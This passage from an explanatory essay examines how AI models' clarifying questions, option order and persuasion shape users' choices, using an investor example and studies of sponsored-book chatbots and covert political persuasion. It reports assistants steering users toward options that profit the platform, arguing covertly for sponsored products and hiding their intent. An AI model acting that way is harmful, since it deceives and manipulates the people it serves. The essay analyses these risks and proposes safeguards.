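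Suppose four funds would be worth 10, 6, 2 and 2 to Ana, and the assistant earns most from the one worth 6. It asks whether she would like that fund or something else. The other three are worth 4.67 on average, so she takes the fund worth 6 and never learns about the one worth 10. The assistant hasn't lied, and she has chosen the better of the two options it offered. In this model, the user never wishes she had answered an earlier question differently.

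However, Banchio and colleagues prove that no series of questions can lead the user to an option worth less to her than the average of all the options. For Ana that average is 5, so the assistant can't lead her to either of the funds worth 2. The assistant also doesn't know her values in advance. If it always opens with the same recommendation, some users will reject it and end up with the option that earns the assistant least. The assistant gets its best guarantee by choosing the opening recommendation at random, with higher probabilities for more profitable options. With n options, this earns it at least 1/(n − 1) of what it could earn if it knew her values, which is a third for Ana's four funds.

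In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares a predictable assistant to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first. He argues that such systems need some unpredictability to work properly, which counts against demands for full transparency. In the paper, though, the randomness protects the platform's payoff. Users benefit only if that payoff reflects something good for them, such as safety or a variety of sources, two possibilities the researchers mention.

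Competition protects users more directly. If Ana might leave and buy elsewhere, the assistant gains most by sometimes showing her a longer list of funds. If she can't buy elsewhere and doesn't know about the funds it hides, it gains most by showing her only the most profitable one.

The user in this model always senses the true averages, so persuasion would not help the assistant. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a large catalog. They picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored" and promoted these in different ways. Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored.

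| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy at naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Put them at the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Put them first in a chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Had the chatbot argue for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Had it argue for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Had it argue for them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

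Listing the books first made little difference in the chat, unlike in the robo-advisor trial. This may be because people could read about each book, whereas an investor asked how large a loss they could tolerate has to come up with a figure. Persuasion made a large difference, and labels barely reduced its effect. The chatbots' most effective techniques seem to have been adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. An assistant that writes a line of explanation under each option in a question panel could do the same.

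Participants could exchange their book for a dollar. Those who had used a persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as everyone else, and the share who kept it fell by only about 5 percentage points when the researchers revealed which books they had promoted. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. But more than 60 percent in every group took the dollar, so most can't have cared much about their choice. Many of the books might have suited them about equally well.

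Other studies of shopping have similar findings. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) found that 36 percent of people given a hypothetical choice between two products would switch depending on which one the assistant favored. An article on ProMarket describes conversational recommenders that nudged people to spend more without their noticing. It adds that consumer law has traditionally dealt with false claims, omissions and recognizable advertising, whereas these recommenders work through exposure and framing.

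### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Covert influence looks much weaker when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built. After four ordinary weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point in a yes-or-no vote. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and then a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view moved their opinion by 21 points.

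The covert chatbot had few chances to discuss basic income, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more. Forty percent of the group never had a conversation that mentioned the subject. When it did come up, the chatbot typically spent only 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings heard more arguments but were no more persuaded. The group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than other users did and was less inclined to keep using it.

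This is only partly reassuring about clarifying questions. A chatbot with a hidden political aim has to wait for its subject to come up, whereas a clarifying question arrives when the person has a decision to make. The influence also doesn't need to last if the assistant acts on the answer at once. Among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to raise its subject in the day before the final survey, the covert effect was about three times as large as in the whole group. The researchers warn against reading this comparison as causal, but it would make sense if the influence faded quickly.

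However, a clarifying question is short, like the passing mentions that persuaded so few people. A company whose assistant steered users more forcefully might also lose them once they noticed.

### Are new preferences easier to move?

Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because they expected persuasion to be easier on a topic about which few Americans have a firm view. Yet the covert effect was no larger among people who started near the middle of the scale than among those with more extreme views. The open conversation may have moved people near the middle somewhat more, but that result depends on how the data are analyzed.

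However, distance from the middle of the scale is a poor measure of how settled a view is. Someone can be firmly neutral, or can tick "strongly agree" about a subject she first considered that morning. The study also covered only one policy, so it can't show whether views on a more familiar one would have been harder to change.

Kanwal and Tran cite studies in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their original preference was weak or uncertain. In the survey of American investors, the order of the options affected answers about opinions much more than answers about facts, which fits this pattern. An assistant could therefore probably move a newly formed preference more easily than a settled one, but nobody has measured the difference for an assistant's own questions.

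An assistant would run less risk by steering a new preference than a settled one, even if new preferences were no easier to change. Someone with a settled preference who ends up in the wrong fund can compare it with what she wanted, and she is likely to complain, which lowers the assistant's score. If Ana had no view beforehand, she has nothing to compare the fund with and may be equally satisfied with either portfolio, at least until the first bad year. Training on user satisfaction would therefore discourage steering mainly when people already know what they want.

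## Ways to limit the assistant's influence on the answer

An assistant can't entirely avoid influencing Ana's decision. If it lists three goals for her money, one of them has to come first. If it doesn't ask, it has to guess, and its guess will mostly reflect what other people want.

Economists illustrate this problem with a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. The director has to put something at the front. She could arrange the food to do her customers the most good, or try to give them what they would choose on their own. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who made the example famous, argued that the second policy makes no sense, because if the arrangement determines what people take, there is nothing they would choose on their own. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) retell the story in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* before criticizing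 what Sunstein and Thaler built on it. Kanwal and Tran likewise start from the point that any design of an AI system makes some actions easier than others.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, and many wanted it to be impartial or to "leave the decision to the human". An assistant can partly meet this demand by not pushing for a particular answer and by making its remaining influence smaller and easier to see.

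### Shuffling the options

The easiest safeguard is to list the options in random order. A scrambled list of amounts would be confusing, so for those the program can choose at random between ascending and descending order. This prevents the assistant from choosing an order that favors a particular answer. Shuffling does little good, though, if one option is still labeled "Recommended".

Shuffling the options also doesn't improve Ana's answer. If the order determines which one she taps, shuffling leaves her choice to chance. But it does let a company measure how many of its clients' answers depend on the order.

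Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to do this when each person answers only once. In the survey of American investors, 39 percent said they could tolerate a loss of 40 percent when that answer came first, and 28 percent said so when it came last. Suppose that the order pushes everyone it affects toward the answer at the top. Then anyone who chose the 40 percent loss when it came last would also have chosen it when it came first, so 28 percent of investors choose it either way. Anyone who rejected it when it came first would also have rejected it when it came last, so 61 percent never choose it. The answers of the remaining 11 percent depend on the order. In symbols,

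consistent share = P(last) + 1 − P(first) = 0.28 + 0.61 = 0.89

P(first) and P(last) are the shares of investors who choose the answer when it is listed first and when it is listed last. Among the consistent investors, about 31 percent (0.28 / 0.89) choose the 40 percent loss.

The calculation assumes that the survey assigned the orders at random, which it did, and that order influences everyone in the same direction. The second assumption is less certain because some people may favor the end of a list. The last column of this table shows the result if 10 in 100 investors favor the end.

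| Type of investor | Share if order pushes one way | Share if 10 in 100 favor the end |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the 40 percent loss in either position | 28% | 18% |
| Never chooses it | 61% | 51% |
| Chooses it only when it comes first | 11% | 21% |
| Chooses it only when it comes last | 0% | 10% |

Both columns fit the survey equally well, but in the second, the order determines the answers of 31 percent of investors. The most extreme split that fits the data would raise that share to 67 percent, so 11 percent is a minimum.

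Giving the same answer in both orders doesn't prove that a preference is settled, either. Goldin and Reck assume that consistent people choose what they really prefer, but admit that this assumption fails for people who make the same mistake every time. Some of the 89 percent might well have answered differently if the question had described the money they would keep instead of the money they would lose.

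### Acting for the 11 percent

This question doesn't reveal a settled preference for the 11 percent. The company can't tell which clients they are, but it can find out which kinds of client are most affected. If the gap between the two orders were 22 points among first-time investors and 11 points overall, first-time investors would be twice as common among the order-dependent clients as among clients in general. The company could then give first-time investors more help, but a company that earns commission could use the same figures to decide which clients to steer.

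The answers of consistent clients can fill the gap only if otherwise similar inconsistent clients want the same things. Goldin and Reck find evidence from company pensions that they may not. Employees whose choice depended on whether the plan enrolled them automatically were more likely than other employees to prefer being enrolled.

Another approach is to make the order matter less and see what people choose. Suppose that giving investors more time changed the two figures from 39 and 28 percent to 36 and 30. Two more people in every 100 would choose the 40 percent loss whichever position it was in, and three more would never choose it. So of the five whose answers had become consistent, two would prefer it. This inference assumes that extra time only helps people find what they already wanted. Someone like Ana might instead form her preference during that time.

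Ana may also have had no settled view on losses before the assistant asked. In that case the assistant shouldn't record that she can tolerate a 40 percent loss, because her answer came from the way the options were listed. It still has to do something with the money, and the most defensible choice is one she can easily reverse. It could leave most of the 20,000 in savings, put a small part in a share fund, and ask again once she has seen the fund fall. She should know that she would miss some growth this way if shares do well.

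### Asking again and asking differently

An assistant can check whether Ana's preference is settled by asking her again later, rewording the question or reordering the options. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend using these three checks on people who rate AI replies, along with a fourth that compares a person's answers to different questions about the same value. In existing data, they found one person who had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another person gave harmfulness ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, although the requests meant the same thing in different technical words. When two requests had equivalent meanings, about one in six pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

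They suggest discarding answers that seem to have no opinion behind them and treating constructed answers with caution. An assistant could apply similar caution to its notes about Ana by marking an answer as tentative until she has given it twice in different words.

Repeated questions take up people's time, so Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating only a small sample. An assistant could save them for decisions that are hard to undo. But repeating a question can't catch a misunderstanding that is the same in every version. If Ana takes "risk" to mean losing her money for good, and the assistant takes it to mean ups and downs in price, she could answer every version consistently and still end up in the wrong fund. Goldin and Reck also note that seeing one version can affect how people answer the next.

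The assistant could instead start with an open question, such as "What is this money for?", and show a list only afterwards. Ana can then bring up her aunt's forty years of saving before she sees buttons that present the choice as one between growth and income. The list may still remind her of something she left out. But typing takes longer than tapping, and the assistant has to interpret what she writes. An open question also doesn't help people who can't yet put what they want into words, like the writer who knew only that her essay needed a different tone.

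A list of choices can at least include an option for people who have no answer. Ghafouri and colleagues report that adding "I don't know" to a survey dramatically changes the distribution of answers. An assistant would do better to offer two such buttons, "Either is fine" for people who are happy to let it choose and "I can't tell yet" for people who want help or more time. But some people who could have answered with a little thought will press one of them to save effort, and they will then get the assistant's default.

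A button marked "Explain the difference" helps when Ana lacks facts, but it can also make her too trusting. Research reviewed by Zheng and colleagues found that explanations can make people accept wrong recommendations as well as right ones, while links to sources can help people reject wrong answers. An explanation of a fund's fees should therefore link to the fund's own documents.

### Showing what an answer will do

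Ana's answer to "What matters most for this money?" triggers a purchase, although the question sounds as if it is about her attitudes. The assistant could state under each button what it will do if she picks it, for example: "I will put all 20,000 in a share fund tomorrow. You can sell at any time, but you may get back less." She would then be choosing between actions. This might have helped the Chinese investors who apparently realized only when they reached the recommendation that their risk category didn't suit them.

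The assistant also has to word the consequences, so it must again choose between "13,000 kept" and "7,000 lost". It can show both, but fewer people will read the longer panel to the end.

Making influence visible may not be enough to counteract it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people who received AI advice tailored to their personal context reported feeling more influenced than other participants did, but noticing this didn't appear to help them resist. They also rated the AI no worse, so a company that tracks only ratings would see no sign of a problem.

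### Drafts that are easy to undo

A draft lets Ana react to something concrete. The assistant could show her a complete portfolio, with its fees and its worst past year, and buy nothing until she approves it. If Simonson is right that people have dispositions they can discover only through experience, she would learn even more from a small trial purchase.

But people tend to keep what they already have, as the coffee mug experiments showed, so Ana may keep a trial fund she would not have picked from a list.

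What happens if she does nothing therefore matters a great deal. Goldin and Reck imagine an internet company that gets permission to use personal data from 40 percent of customers when they have to opt in and from 65 percent when they have to opt out. By their method, the default would determine the answer for a quarter of the customers. An assistant that buys a fund and offers to reverse the purchase within a week is using an opt-out. For a purchase as large as Ana's, waiting for her approval is safer, although it leaves the money idle if she forgets to reply.

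### Fixing the question in advance

To steer an answer, the asker must know which question tends to produce which answer. A developer can prevent steering by writing one question for everybody, or by making the assistant commit to its wording before it sees anything about Ana that would help it predict her reply. Both methods are related to, but simpler than, having the assistant pursue the goal she would have named without its involvement.

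A fixed question is also much easier for outsiders to inspect than millions of improvised ones. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* calls for independent audits of personalized systems. An auditor could test a fixed question with its options in both orders and publish the difference in answers.

A fixed question that suits most savers might miss the one fact that matters for Ana, and much of the benefit of a good assistant comes from asking about that fact. Fixing the question also moves the opportunity to steer the answer from the assistant to the developer, who may know that listing the adventurous options first raises risk scores. Kanwal and Tran separate what an AI system does from how designers arrange the interaction around it, so that each can be held to account. An assistant that writes its own panels makes this separation less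 clear, because it also does part of the designers' job.

### Checking the points already discussed

People who have answered an assistant's questions are more likely to accept an error in the part they were asked about. The assistant could counter this by comparing its recommendation with everything the user has said and showing them the result, for example, "You asked to be able to withdraw at any time. This fund locks your money for two years." If it can't detect such conflicts reliably, it can ask the user to check the part its questions covered.

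Earlier experiments that Zheng and colleagues cite suggest that such prompts can help, since making people deliberate can reduce their reliance on bad advice. But it also makes them like the system less. One respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) wrote that having to check "seems to defeat the purpose of AI". Others wanted to know how they were supposed to check, which favors a prompt that names one requirement over a general warning at the bottom of the screen. Companies that train or select their assistants on user ratings would have a reason to drop these prompts even if they worked.

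This kind of check also works only if the user has a preference that didn't come from the assistant's question. Ana can compare a two-year lock-in with her wish to withdraw at any time. But if she made up her preference for growth when she saw the button, comparing the fund with that answer will only show that the two match.

### Which influence is acceptable

All these safeguards leave some influence, so designers also need a standard for judging it. Economists and AI researchers disagree about what that standard should be.

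In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) rely on choices alone and make no claims about the preferences behind them. Under their rule, option A beats option B if the person never chooses B when both are available, whatever the order, timing or wording. If her choices conflict, neither option beats the other, and an adviser must accept the ambiguity.

The rule needs a way to separate features of an option from features of the act of choosing. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else decided on the person's behalf. A red car is still red when somebody else picks it. But the number Ana saw just before choosing is part of her act of choosing, so it shouldn't count as a difference between the funds.

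This standard can narrow the options even with Ana's circle of choices, in which she picks shares over savings, savings over bonds and bonds over shares. Suppose she would pick shares whenever she saw all three. Shares then beat savings, and savings beat bonds. Shares and bonds don't beat each other, because she picks bonds from the pair and shares from the full list. Only shares are unbeaten, so they are the only acceptable choice from the three. If she picked bonds from some displays of the full list, however, both shares and bonds would be acceptable, and the rule would exclude only savings.

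An assistant that follows this standard has a lot of freedom. It may buy any option that remains, and anything she chooses under an accepted wording counts as a choice that can't be improved on. Her protection therefore has to come from deciding which wordings to accept. Bernheim and Rangel would leave out choices in which the person misunderstood her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left and step into traffic coming from the right. Stepping out is poor evidence of what they wanted, because they thought the road was clear. If Ana taps "growth" without realizing that it means a two-year lock-in, the assistant may set that answer aside.

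The assistant should not simply go with the answer the user gives most often. Anyone can make an answer more common by adding variants of the wording that produces it, and a rare wording may be the one that made the facts clear to her. Asking her which answer should count doesn't settle the matter either, because that question has its own wording and she could then be asked about that choice too.

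Many economists want to work out what a person would choose if she made no mistakes. Infante and colleagues object that this assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, held back by faulty psychology. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter, and then give him unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. Joe now knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him, but these facts may not determine one right choice. If they don't, he makes no error by taking whatever is in front, so removing his mistakes may not reveal a preference.

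Infante and colleagues' other example is Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory who noticed that his own choices between gambles broke its rules. He redescribed the gambles as tickets in a lottery, consulted his taste again, and changed one of his choices. He felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he had answered a third question and decided to trust that answer more, and that another line of thought might have led him to a different conclusion.

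On their view, an assistant may tidy Ana's conflicting answers into a consistent risk profile if it needs one in order to act, but it should present the profile as a working assumption, not as what she truly wants. It may also just follow the choice she makes at the time, since people who know that context affects them may still want their agents to respect their choices. This guards against an assistant that overrules her, but protects her less from one that profits from the order of the buttons. Economists still dispute whether correcting people's preferences assumes an inner rational agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that it need not, because the correction can appeal to standards of consistency instead of an ideal process of reasoning.

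*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that general-purpose assistants should not treat preferences as their final target. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, and preferences change with context, so the goal of satisfying them doesn't settle which ones count. Matching preferences is good enough for narrow jobs like buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. A general assistant should instead meet standards for a good assistant that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on.

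This approach lets us fault a question without knowing what Ana wants, just as we can say that an adviser shouldn't word a question to earn more commission without knowing the client's true tolerance for loss. A good adviser may explain, suggest a small start, and decline to treat a hurried tap as consent to invest an inheritance. The difficulty is writing standards precise enough for software. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* makes a start by sorting what an assistant may adapt to its user. The assistant may freely adapt tone and format, needs safeguards and user control to adapt on sensitive topics, and must keep factual accuracy and safety information the same for everyone. The paper also proposes letting users contest, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. That right would help Ana only if the note "prefers growth"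 included the question and the list that produced it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use assistants in practice, asks whether an AI system changes a person's judgments or actions in ways that don't reflect her "authentic values". That standard would rule out pushing Ana into oil shares if she cares about the climate. It is less useful for bonds, because she has no values about them to distort. The paper's warning against guidance that bypasses a person's own judgment is more useful for bonds, because it concerns how she reached her answer.

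Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how far an AI system may change its user. Besides requiring that she approve of the result afterwards, they would forbid a system to add to her factual errors or to deepen conflicts between her short-term wants and long-term commitments. When her preferences are uncertain, the system should keep her options open, which supports the small, reversible start for Ana. They would also limit the total shift in preferences and its speed:

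Σ D(t) ≤ B, and D(t) ≤ δ at every step t

Here D(t) is the distance between her expected preferences with the assistant and those expected under some baseline, B is the total shift allowed, and δ is the largest shift allowed at any one time.

Because the formula compares averages, it can miss some influence. An assistant that pushed Ana hard toward either shares or bonds, depending on a coin toss, might leave the average unchanged. The choice of baseline matters even more. Kanwal and Tran leave it open, saying that it should depend on the setting. A teaching system, for example, might have to match a human tutor. If the baseline for Ana is no assistant at all, she may never form a view on bonds, and even a fair explanation would count toward the limit on influence. If the baseline is a good human adviser, the same explanation might not count, but someone must first decide what a good adviser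 would have asked her.
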